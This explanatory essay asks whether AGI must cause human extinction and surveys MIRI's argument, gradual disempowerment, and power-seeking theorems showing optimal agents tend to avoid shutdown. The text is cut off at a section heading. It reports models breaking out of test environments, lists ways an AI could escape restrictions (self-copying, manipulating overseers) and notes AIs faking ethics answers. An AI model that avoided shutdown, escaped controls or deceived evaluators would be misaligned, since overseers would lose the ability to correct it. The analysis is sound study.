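# Whether artificial general intelligence must lead to human extinction, and the mathematical arguments for coexistence

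## What it means to say that extinction is not necessary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of cognitive work that humans can do. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control of the world, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this concern at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Some researchers now hold that building AGI would cause human extinction. Others reply that it need not, and several offer a proof or a formal model, such as a proof that a safe machine exists among all possible machines, or a game in which an AI does better by trading with people than by fighting them. The other side also has formal results, including proofs that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently capable system. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "extinction is not necessary" can mean several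 things, and readers easily mistake a proof of one for a proof of another.

### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, and organised groups of them, at nearly all cognitive work. It is much more capable than AGI, and the best-known argument for extinction is about superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) links the two in its essay *The Problem*, forecasting that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to systems that surpass humans in every capacity, including science and war. Anyone who doubts that forecast can accept everything MIRI writes about superintelligence and still deny that AGI leads to extinction.

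Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what humans want, but writers differ on how close the match must be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, sets almost the lowest possible standard in his essay *AGI Ruin*: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the word for the degree to which a system, whether a machine, an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want. An AI could therefore meet Yudkowsky's standard while satisfying little of what humans want.

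Extinction is the death of all humans, so a disease that killed nine people in ten would be an unprecedented catastrophe but not extinction. In one of MIRI's examples, an AI that does not regard people as a threat still causes extinction by building self-replicating machinery so fast that waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. Coexistence means that humans survive in the long run in a world that also contains AGI, regardless of who is in control or how well people live. It includes a world in which AGI runs most laboratories and factories but elected governments can still change its instructions or shut it down, as well as one in which people live comfortably but make no decisions.

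The term "existential risk" often includes outcomes other than extinction. MIRI uses it to mean the risk of human extinction or similarly bad outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. A person's estimate of existential risk is therefore usually higher than their estimate of extinction risk would be.

### Survival without control

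Kulveit and colleagues give the most detailed account of how people might survive but lose control. They begin by asking why economies and states serve people at all. They attribute this partly to voting and consumer choice, but mostly to the fact that these systems need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and the army. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. People earn money because their work is useful, and then spend it on what they want.

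If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, most income no longer goes to workers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to competitors that do not. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some oil states. All of this can happen even if no AI plots anything and each does exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder and a harsher form of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people receive 60. If it grows to 10,000 units and people receive 1% of that, they get 100 units, so they are two-thirds richer even though 99% of output goes elsewhere. The paper compares this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose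 art and culture are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who are marginal within modern states. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper compares their position to that of cattle on an industrial farm.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the process could go all the way to extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes a great deal of land and energy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled while firms and armies still needed human staff, the mechanism would stall too. But the relative form, in which AGI exists and humans are alive but not in control, only has to be coherent to show that losing control does not logically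 entail extinction. An argument that people will lose control to AGI is therefore not enough to show that they will die. Even a proof that they will survive would leave open whether anyone would want to live that way.

### Four claims

Arguments about extinction and AGI support or attack four different claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Every feasible future containing AGI includes human extinction | One feasible future with AGI and living humans |
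| Possibility | At least one feasible future containing AGI does not include human extinction | A proof that every such future ends in extinction |
| Conditional | Humans survive if certain stated conditions hold | One feasible future in which the conditions hold and everyone dies |
| Likelihood | Humans will probably survive, given how developers are in fact building AGI | Good evidence that survival is no more probable than extinction |

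An outcome can be likely without being necessary. Suppose a commuter warns that anyone who takes the 8.15 bus must miss the nine o'clock train. On Monday a hundred people take the bus and one of them catches the train. That one case refutes "must", but the other ninety-nine missed the train, and a stranger who boards the same bus on Tuesday should still expect to miss it. Now suppose that the passenger who caught the train ran from the bus stop to the platform, and that anyone who runs will catch it. This conditional claim is useful to people who can run, but it doesn't help a passenger with a broken leg, and it leaves open how many of Tuesday's passengers will run.

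Either extinction is inevitable or survival is possible, and both cannot be true. If survival is likely, it is also possible, but it can be possible without being likely. Claims that humanity survives if certain conditions hold are the easiest to misread. If no feasible future meets the conditions, such a claim is true but gives no reason to expect survival. If the conditions can be met and do guarantee survival, then survival is at least as probable as the conditions. For example, if the conditions have a 3% chance of holding, the guarantee shows only that the chance of survival is at least 3%. Whether humanity survives in the other 97% of cases depends on other things.

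The claim also depends on what "feasible" means. The word may cover every future that is free of contradiction, every future that the laws of physics allow, or only the futures that people can reach from here with the methods and time they have. A design for a safe superintelligence that nobody could discover before 2200 would make survival physically possible but still out of reach. Writers on alignment are often careless about this distinction. *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers tend to assert such solvability in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, and that few have reasoned it through.

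The usual way to establish a possibility claim is an existence proof, which shows that something with a given property exists but may not show how to find or build it. For example, among any 367 people, at least two must share a birthday, but the proof does not identify them. Many of the conditional claims come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium because no single driver would do better on the right. When the parties interact repeatedly, the results depend heavily on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. At a yearly factor of 0.9, a payment of 100 next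 year is worth 90 today to the agent.

### Who holds what

MIRI's essay states that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", which is a weaker claim than the one MIRI is known for, that AGI means certain death. Its research leaders put the probability above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The essay also says there are probably ways in principle to build AI without the dangerous defects, though it treats them as a distant hope. Yudkowsky is blunter in *AGI Ruin*: "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He estimates that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. We have no such textbook, and if an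 attempt kills everyone, nobody will be left to try again.

MIRI accepts the possibility claim in its broad sense but rejects the likelihood claim for developers' current approach. A mathematical proof that a safe superintelligence can exist would therefore not contradict anything MIRI has said.

Critics often miss that the prediction of extinction is conditional. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In a sentence that Lawfare quotes from the book, they predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Soares made the same qualification in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Yet *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, the review in Reason, describes them as believing that research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which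 will inevitably kill everyone. That misstates their position on both points. MIRI wants a worldwide ban, which would be pointless if the machines were bound to arrive, and the prediction of death depends on the methods used to build them. In fairness to the reviewer, the book's title omits the condition, and one sentence of *The Problem* repeats the title almost word for word.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closer to claiming that extinction is necessary, likening permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. But even he concludes only that nobody can guarantee safety for ever. That does not make catastrophe certain, just as most bridges stand although nobody can guarantee that they will never fall. Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. He expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep them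 manageable, and advances to spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) laid out LeCun's and Yampolskiy's reasoning premise by premise. They used a set of language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired pessimists' conclusions with optimists', 82% of the 9,182 pairs were contradictory. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of the field, and the reasons people give in an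 interview may differ from what motivates them. Still, disagreements about speed and recovery concern how likely extinction is and under what conditions, so a proof about what is possible in principle would do little to settle them.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

These distinctions mostly concerned specialists until September 2026. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could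 kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, personally estimated the chance at more than 10% within ten years, and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Neither Coxon nor Hubinger said that extinction must happen. Coxon's "could" means that some feasible futures end in extinction, though many others may not. Hubinger's figure is a lower bound on a probability.

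Coxon's warning spread much further than earlier ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the post was viewed more than 100 million times within days, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar OpenAI resignation post in May 2024. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing, because by September most Americans had turned against new data centres, and politicians of both parties took up the alarm at once. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", a process described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

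One reply was that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Coxon responded in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the resignation came two months before any of the Anthropic shares on offer would have vested. This rules out share value as Coxon's motive, but not as a motive for colleagues who stayed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the responses, especially Hubinger's, more shocking than the claims, since former employees had made similar claims before.

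Other sceptics disputed the argument itself. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, doubts that AI would have the motive or the capability to wipe out humanity. Franzen argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that if one did attack, people could fight back with comparably powerful AIs on their side. The first argument assumes that intelligence brings good will, which MIRI denies. The second holds only if somebody has already aligned a very powerful AI, which MIRI thinks developers do not know how to do. Franzen worries more about people using AI to kill other people.

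In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October, Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and on a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand. Ball says openly that the objection is to this framing and that numbers and probabilities are beside the point. The argument is a good reason to stop treating employees' fears as expert measurements, but it doesn't bear on whether the fears are correct, because a story can serve its tellers and also be true. A year earlier, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the MIRI book's case is a story no evidence could refute. They also have an interest in the outcome, since they write that critics tell them their own work will destroy the world.

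The argument was still going on when Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the sale raised more than $81 billion. They also report that the Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, had led a public statement the day before on the severe risks of Anthropic's work. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed it, including Nobel laureates and Fields medallists.

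## Why almost any goal is said to lead to extinction

In MIRI's case for extinction, an AI kills people because they are in the way of its goal, not because it hates them. The case relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. For example, someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to build a casino both need land and money. If nearly every goal calls for the same dangerous means, people can predict that a future AI will be dangerous without knowing what it will want.

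### MIRI's argument

The argument that MIRI makes in *The Problem* comes down to four premises about a superintelligence that developers build with current methods:

1. It will have goals that differ from ours.
2. For almost any such goal, it will do better by gaining resources and control and by staying in operation.
3. It will be capable enough to do this against human resistance.
4. Almost no such goal, pursued that far, leaves people anywhere to live.

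The premise about goals rests on how developers make modern AI. A training process adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's output scores well. Nobody writes the goals in directly, and engineers cannot yet tell from the numbers what the finished system will pursue. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who crave sugar and fat, cravings that once led to good nutrition and now lead to junk food. MIRI argues that training would likewise leave an AI with goals that match the intended one for a while and diverge from it later. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to pursue its goals stubbornly, because long projects require sticking to the same target despite obstacles, and AI companies are trying to build systems that do this.

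The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, answers that goals can differ from ours without being deadly. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The argument for extinction needs an AI that gives human survival almost no weight, or one that can want so much of something else that it outweighs human survival. Thorstad thinks the recorded training failures are far less extreme, and many involve very simple systems. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Language models understand instructions much better. Thorstad told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research,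 as a machine does in an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

MIRI replies that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. A machine that wanted power, and knew people were watching, would also give the approved answer. So Thorstad's experiment reveals little about what such a model would do if it could take over, though it counts against the older picture of a machine too literal-minded to grasp what its makers meant. The models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 are better evidence of what systems do when they have the chance, but their breaking into computers does not show that they give human survival no weight.

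MIRI uses chess to illustrate instrumental convergence. The program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because this helps it win, and it has no feelings about them. Suppose an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. A person who tries to switch the AI off or give it a new goal is also an obstacle, because either change would leave the ball at the bottom.

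Thorstad separates three claims that arguments of this kind tend to merge:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

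The ball on the hill supports Goal Realization, but the case for extinction needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. A defender of MIRI can reply that this restraint comes from values that the AI would not have. This is fair, but it makes instrumental convergence depend on the premise about goals, since an AI with even a few decent values might show the same restraint.

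On capability, MIRI notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to beating every human player in three days. As a lower bound, MIRI pictures a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do, so that each week gives them about two hundred years of thought. Go is a favourable example for MIRI, however, since chess programs took decades to get from their first full games to beating the world champion in 1997. If AI systems stay near human level for several years, people can study them and use them to guard against their successors. MIRI replies that lessons from systems too weak to take over must still hold for the first system strong enough to do so, and nobody can safely test that in advance. This shows that some risk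 remains however slowly AI improves, but not that the lessons would probably fail, so a critic who expects slow progress can accept the point and still put the danger much lower than MIRI does.

The last premise is about what a victorious AI would do with the planet. MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without malice, and argues that most of the outcomes an AI might pursue are incompatible with human life. Some critics appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party who is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading, and gives the example of horses, which people turned into glue once they had cars. But horses still exist because some people are fond of them, as MIRI partly concedes when it writes that their fate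 came to depend on sentiment. The example is good evidence that usefulness cannot protect a weaker species forever, but it leaves open whether an AI with no such sentiment would spare humans if doing so took very few of its resources.

### The power-seeking theorems

Instrumental convergence began as an argument from examples like these. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proved a version of it. Critics had suggested that people who expect AI to seek power are merely projecting human instincts onto machines, and the researchers wanted to find out whether the tendency could arise without those instincts.

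They worked with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite list of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines either the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much discounted reward as possible.

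The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the reward for already being in s. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there for ever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one neighbouring state has a POWER of 2/3, because it can pick the better of two draws.

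These figures depend on the distribution. If all the reward lay in the shutdown state, then shutdown would have the most POWER. To get a result that holds for any distribution, Turner and colleagues permute the rewards, which means keeping the same numbers but changing which states receive them. The full set of permuted versions is the orbit. They write that one quantity is at least as great as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, the versions in which it is strictly greater are at least as numerous as the versions in which it is strictly smaller. A single reward function counts as a distribution, so the results cover single reward functions too. The main ones are these:

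- Take every course of action from state t that is uniquely best for some reward function. If swapping the labels of some states turns each of these into a course available from state s, then s has at least as much POWER as t for most distributions, at every discount factor from 0 to 1.
- Suppose that the courses of action open after action a include such a relabelled copy of those open after action b, and that the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) now. Then a is at least as likely to be optimal as b for most distributions, at every discount factor.
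- An agent that cares only about its average reward over unlimited time will settle into some long-run pattern of states. Suppose that one set of patterns includes a relabelled copy of another set, and that neither set shares any state with the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best. Then for most distributions, the optimal pattern is at least as likely to lie in the larger set as in the smaller one.

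A corollary of the result on long-run patterns applies to shutdown. If an agent can reach two or more states in which it can stay for ever, then for most distributions, optimal long-run behaviour is at least as likely to end somewhere else as in any given one of them. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so an agent that aims to end up elsewhere must avoid entering it.

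A small case shows why. An agent chooses once among four outcomes, Off (shutdown), A, B and C, and whichever it chooses lasts for ever. The rewards per step are 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. A reward of r at every step is worth r / (1 − γ) in total, so the agent picks the outcome with the 10, whatever its discount factor. Start with an order that favours shutdown, and swap Off's reward with that of each alternative in turn:

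| | Off | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Off |
| Swap Off and A | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | A |
| Swap Off and B | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | B |
| Swap Off and C | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | C |

There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to four outcomes. Off gets the reward of 10 in 6 of them. Each of those 6 has three partners like the ones in the table, and no two of the 6 share a partner, which accounts for the other 18. So the agent avoids shutdown in three quarters of the assignments. With 99 lasting alternatives to Off, the share would be 99%.

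The definition of "most" in the original paper guarantees only that at least as many versions avoid shutdown as choose it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a stronger result. If n different permutations each turn a preference for shutdown into a preference for something else, and never produce the same version twice, then versions that avoid shutdown outnumber those that choose it by at least n to 1. They also showed that the agent need not be optimal. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, the player can either be killed by a ghost at once or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. The theorem covers any method of choosing that can be redirected from the ghost to the fruit by changing its settings. Even an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random meets the definition, since it survives two times in three.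 The theorem is therefore very general, but an agent that "tends to seek power" in this sense may have no goals at all.

Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI would seek power. The original theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and real systems are rarely optimal. Even in such worlds, gaining more POWER is not always optimal. In a small example in the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions because it is a detour. Still, the theorems do answer the charge of projection, because they show that an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown without any instinct for survival, since shutdown rules out everything else.

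### From avoiding shutdown to killing everyone

Suppose that, in the small case, A is running a factory for people, B is running a telescope for people, and C is a world without people. Three quarters of the assignments still avoid shutdown. But C gets the highest reward in only 6 of the 24, so three quarters also avoid the world without people. By symmetry, the same holds for any single outcome, so the theorem establishes no special link between shutdown and extinction.

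MIRI could reply that C contains many outcomes, because there are far more ways to arrange the Earth without people than with them. If we split C into 97 worlds without people, there are 100 outcomes, and 97% of assignments lead to extinction. But dividing the factory that finely instead would give the opposite answer. The theorem applies once a modeller has listed the states, but it doesn't determine how to list them.

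Thorstad exploits this by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of many harmless states in which the AI counts sheep. The AI can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. In the small case, replacing Off with nine such states gives twelve outcomes, and three quarters of the reward assignments now send the AI to Dreamland. If we trust the count, the danger has an easy fix. If we instead think that a clever AI would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them alike, we can't rely on counting states to predict what it will do, and the original result about shutdown loses its force too.

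A more basic objection is that an agent acts on the reward function it has, and the other reward functions in the orbit do not affect it. Suppose that Thorstad can help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. By the same arithmetic as before, three quarters of the permutations of these values favour a crime. This does not make Thorstad lucky not to be a criminal, because people do not acquire values at random from upbringing and moral learning. Developers do not choose reward functions at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive to seek power in harmful ways. Whether it is hard depends on how training works, which the theorem does not model and which is the subject of MIRI's premise about goals.

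An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), reports a related result by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. If we assume very little about an AI's designers, only a few means are convergent: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less to chance. Power over other people is not among them. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This is not very reassuring, since the AI that MIRI has in mind would presumably find other things to do. Gallow's main result is a stronger objection, because it suggests that nobody can derive a drive for domination from rationality without a further premise about what the AI wants.

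The same paper examines a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which comes closer to the scenario MIRI fears. They divide the universe into regions, and an AI moves resources among them to maximize its total utility. Roughly, they found that the AI will drain a region it is indifferent to whenever it can use the resources better elsewhere. If people live in that region, they lose what they need. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the AI is indifferent to the region.

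The theorems by Turner and colleagues do not include people. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others. They only conjecture that an agent with a discount factor close to 1 would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. An AI that avoids shutdown might copy itself to another computer, persuade its owners to leave it running, make itself too useful to switch off, or attack. Its choice would depend on its goals, its chance of winning and what people offer it. The model would have to include all of these before it could support a conclusion about extinction.

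### Whether any model could settle the question

One response to these gaps is to build a better model, and Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked in *Extinction Risks from AI* what such a model would have to contain. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is named after Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. According to the weak version, almost any goal that people might specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether it is true. It is called weak because extinction has to follow only in the limit of extreme optimisation, which real AI may never approach.

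They start from an argument much like MIRI's. It holds that people cannot specify their values perfectly, and that an AI with an imperfect goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources, which would kill everyone if it went far enough. Restrictions on what the AI may do would fail if it were powerful enough. A model does not have to be accurate to help us judge this argument, but it must include whatever the argument is about. Similarly, a crude model may be good enough to settle whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, but not if the Moon stands still in the model. They use this method to derive five conditions that a model must meet to help us judge the argument, and add a sixth that it must meet for anyone to prove things about it.

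| Condition | Reason | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody built or chose the model mainly to be a reasonably accurate picture of the subject | Nobody can learn about the world from invented contents | The rules of chess are a good model of chess, but not of a medieval war |
| Concepts such as "human", "happy" and "harm" are not basic parts of the model | They are hard to define in physical terms, and a ready-made label hides the difficulty | A model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails |
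| The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything | The AI's incentive to disrupt the world comes from using its parts as resources | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue whose parts are inert, fails |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | People depend on their bodies and their surroundings to survive | A boat-racing game fails, since a crash may kill the captain but not humanity |
| The agent has at least one of four ways round restrictions | The real world offers ample ways to get round any restriction | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft fails |
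| Outstanding experts could find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal | Rigorous theoretical argument requires it, though experiments do not | Some kinds of poker pass, and the real world fails |

They illustrate the four ways round restrictions with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could act through others, by persuading a person to carry out its instructions, so a model might include other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly to what the robot does. It could copy itself onto a nearby computer, so a model might allow copying. It could rub out the chalk, so a model might make every restriction a physical part of the world. Or it could find an unforeseen way to manipulate its overseer, so a model might contain workings unknown to its designer.

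The small case with four outcomes meets the condition about proof, since anyone can solve it at a glance, but it fails nearly all the others. "A world without people" is only a label in it, the agent cannot take anything apart, and the agent faces no restrictions to get round. The real world meets every condition except the one about proof. Kovarik and colleagues think that each condition makes a model harder to analyse, so a model that met all of them might be too complex to prove anything about. The alternative is experiment, but that might require building ever more powerful AI, which would create the danger being studied. The researchers conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "a phenomenon invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

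Kovarik and colleagues present that conclusion as a conjecture. They do not prove that no manageable model can meet all the conditions, and they suggest that researchers could model parts of the question separately. Barnett and colleagues complain that no evidence could refute MIRI's case. If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the difficulty comes partly from the question itself, and a confident claim that AI is safe would be just as hard to test. Their analysis also gives a reason to distrust quick moves from a theorem about a simple model to a forecast of human extinction or survival.

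### Whether intelligence itself is the danger

All of these arguments attribute the danger to an AI whose goals differ from ours. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues from evolutionary biology that the danger lies in general intelligence itself, and that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit it. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, without anything like general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Klotz's "existential risk paradox" is that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of the species that has it.

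The comparison of lifespans has two weaknesses. Klotz admits that it suffers from survivorship bias, since we notice the few ancient lineages that lasted and not the many unintelligent ones that died out. It also compares a single species with whole groups of species. The horseshoe crabs of 450 million years ago were not the species alive today, so it would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with a much larger branch of the tree of life that includes us.

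Klotz next discusses mass extinctions, which did not favour clever animals. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about three quarters of species died out. Small body size, a varied diet and life in burrows or water helped animals to survive, but palaeontologists do not identify brain size as a factor. However, no animal alive then could have detected an asteroid, let alone deflected one, so the extinction shows only that modest differences in animal cognition did not help, not that general intelligence would not have. Klotz calls this objection fair but speculative. There is also evidence that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction today, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. This disadvantage comes from growing a large brain inside a mammal, so it does not apply to software.

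The evidence for the paradox comes from one species, which is still alive. Humans have created the means to destroy themselves, but no species is known to have died of its own general intelligence. Klotz replies that humanity has produced dangers faster than it has learned to control them. That may be true of the past century, but one century of one species cannot establish a law about intelligence. Klotz also points to the lack of any sign of alien civilizations, which might mean that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves before they spread, but grants that this too is speculative.

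Klotz extends the argument to AGI by arguing that any mind able to change the world in powerful ways, whether it runs on neurons or silicon, will be able to change it in ways it cannot predict. This assumes that the ability to act grows faster than the ability to predict. That may be true, but a more intelligent system should also be better at prediction, and Klotz gives no measure that would show which ability grows faster. Even if AGI did tend to endanger itself, a further argument would be needed to show that it would endanger humans. An AI civilisation might wreck its own data centres and leave people alive, or it might ruin the planet for both.

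Klotz claims only that the long-term survival value of general intelligence is an open question, not that humanity is doomed, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. But the point about alignment doesn't depend on the evolutionary history. An AI whose goals exactly match people's can still make a fatal mistake, or give a government a weapon that the government requests. The claim that humans will survive if AI is aligned therefore needs further conditions about how well the AI foresees the results of its actions and what people ask it to do.

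## Proofs that a safe superintelligence is possible

An aligned superintelligence would share people's goals, though it could still make a fatal mistake. Some people doubt that one could exist. If they are right, alignment research cannot succeed, and the only safe course is never to build a superintelligence. Roko, who writes under that name on online AI forums, has published two arguments that they are wrong. The table proof, from 2024, concerns a giant table that lists a response to everything a machine might observe. The replacement proof starts with an accurate machine copy of one person and ends with machines running the world.

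### The table proof

Roko counts a state of the world as reachable if a group of humans could in principle bring it about with their hands, their voices and other means of acting. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Every reachable state has a description of limited length, namely a list of instructions for bringing it about. In bits, Roko takes the list to be no longer than the number of neurons in all the human brains on Earth.
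2. Only finitely many lists are that short, so there are only finitely many reachable states.
3. If we can rank the states, one of them is the best, or several tie for best.
4. Some group of humans could reach the best state by responding in the right way to whatever they observe. A finite table can list each possible observation next to the right response.
5. A finite circuit of logic gates can implement any finite table. A computer with that circuit would respond as the humans would and so reach the same state.

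A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so 8 billion people have about 7 × 10^20 between them, and the number of possible lists has about 2 × 10^20 digits. That number is still finite, which the third step requires because an infinite set may have no best member. For example, there is no largest number below 1, since 0.99 is larger than 0.9, 0.999 is larger than 0.99, and so on.

A greenhouse shows how the last two steps work. Each hour a sensor reads hot or cold, and someone must open or shut a vent. A table for three hours needs a row for every possible series of readings so far, which means 2 rows for the first hour, 4 for the second and 8 for the third, or 14 in all. Each row contains one of two responses, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 possible tables. If a gardener could keep the plants alive whatever the weather, we can be sure that at least one of these tables would too, even without knowing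 which one.

Nobody could build such a table for the whole world. Even for the greenhouse, the number of rows roughly doubles with every extra hour. At 300 hours, the table would have about 4 × 10^90 rows, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Computer scientists know this difficulty from the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. A table with a reply for every possible conversation up to some length would pass, but the resources needed grow exponentially with that length. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson concludes that if computers face a fundamental obstacle to passing, it does not come from computability theory, the study of which problems machines can solve at all. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*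 (2015) estimates that even a table for fairly short conversations would need more space than the observable universe. It adds that human minds hold such conversations, so they cannot work by looking up replies in a table. At least for conversation, then, something much smaller than the table can do the same job.

### Whether the table is a superintelligence

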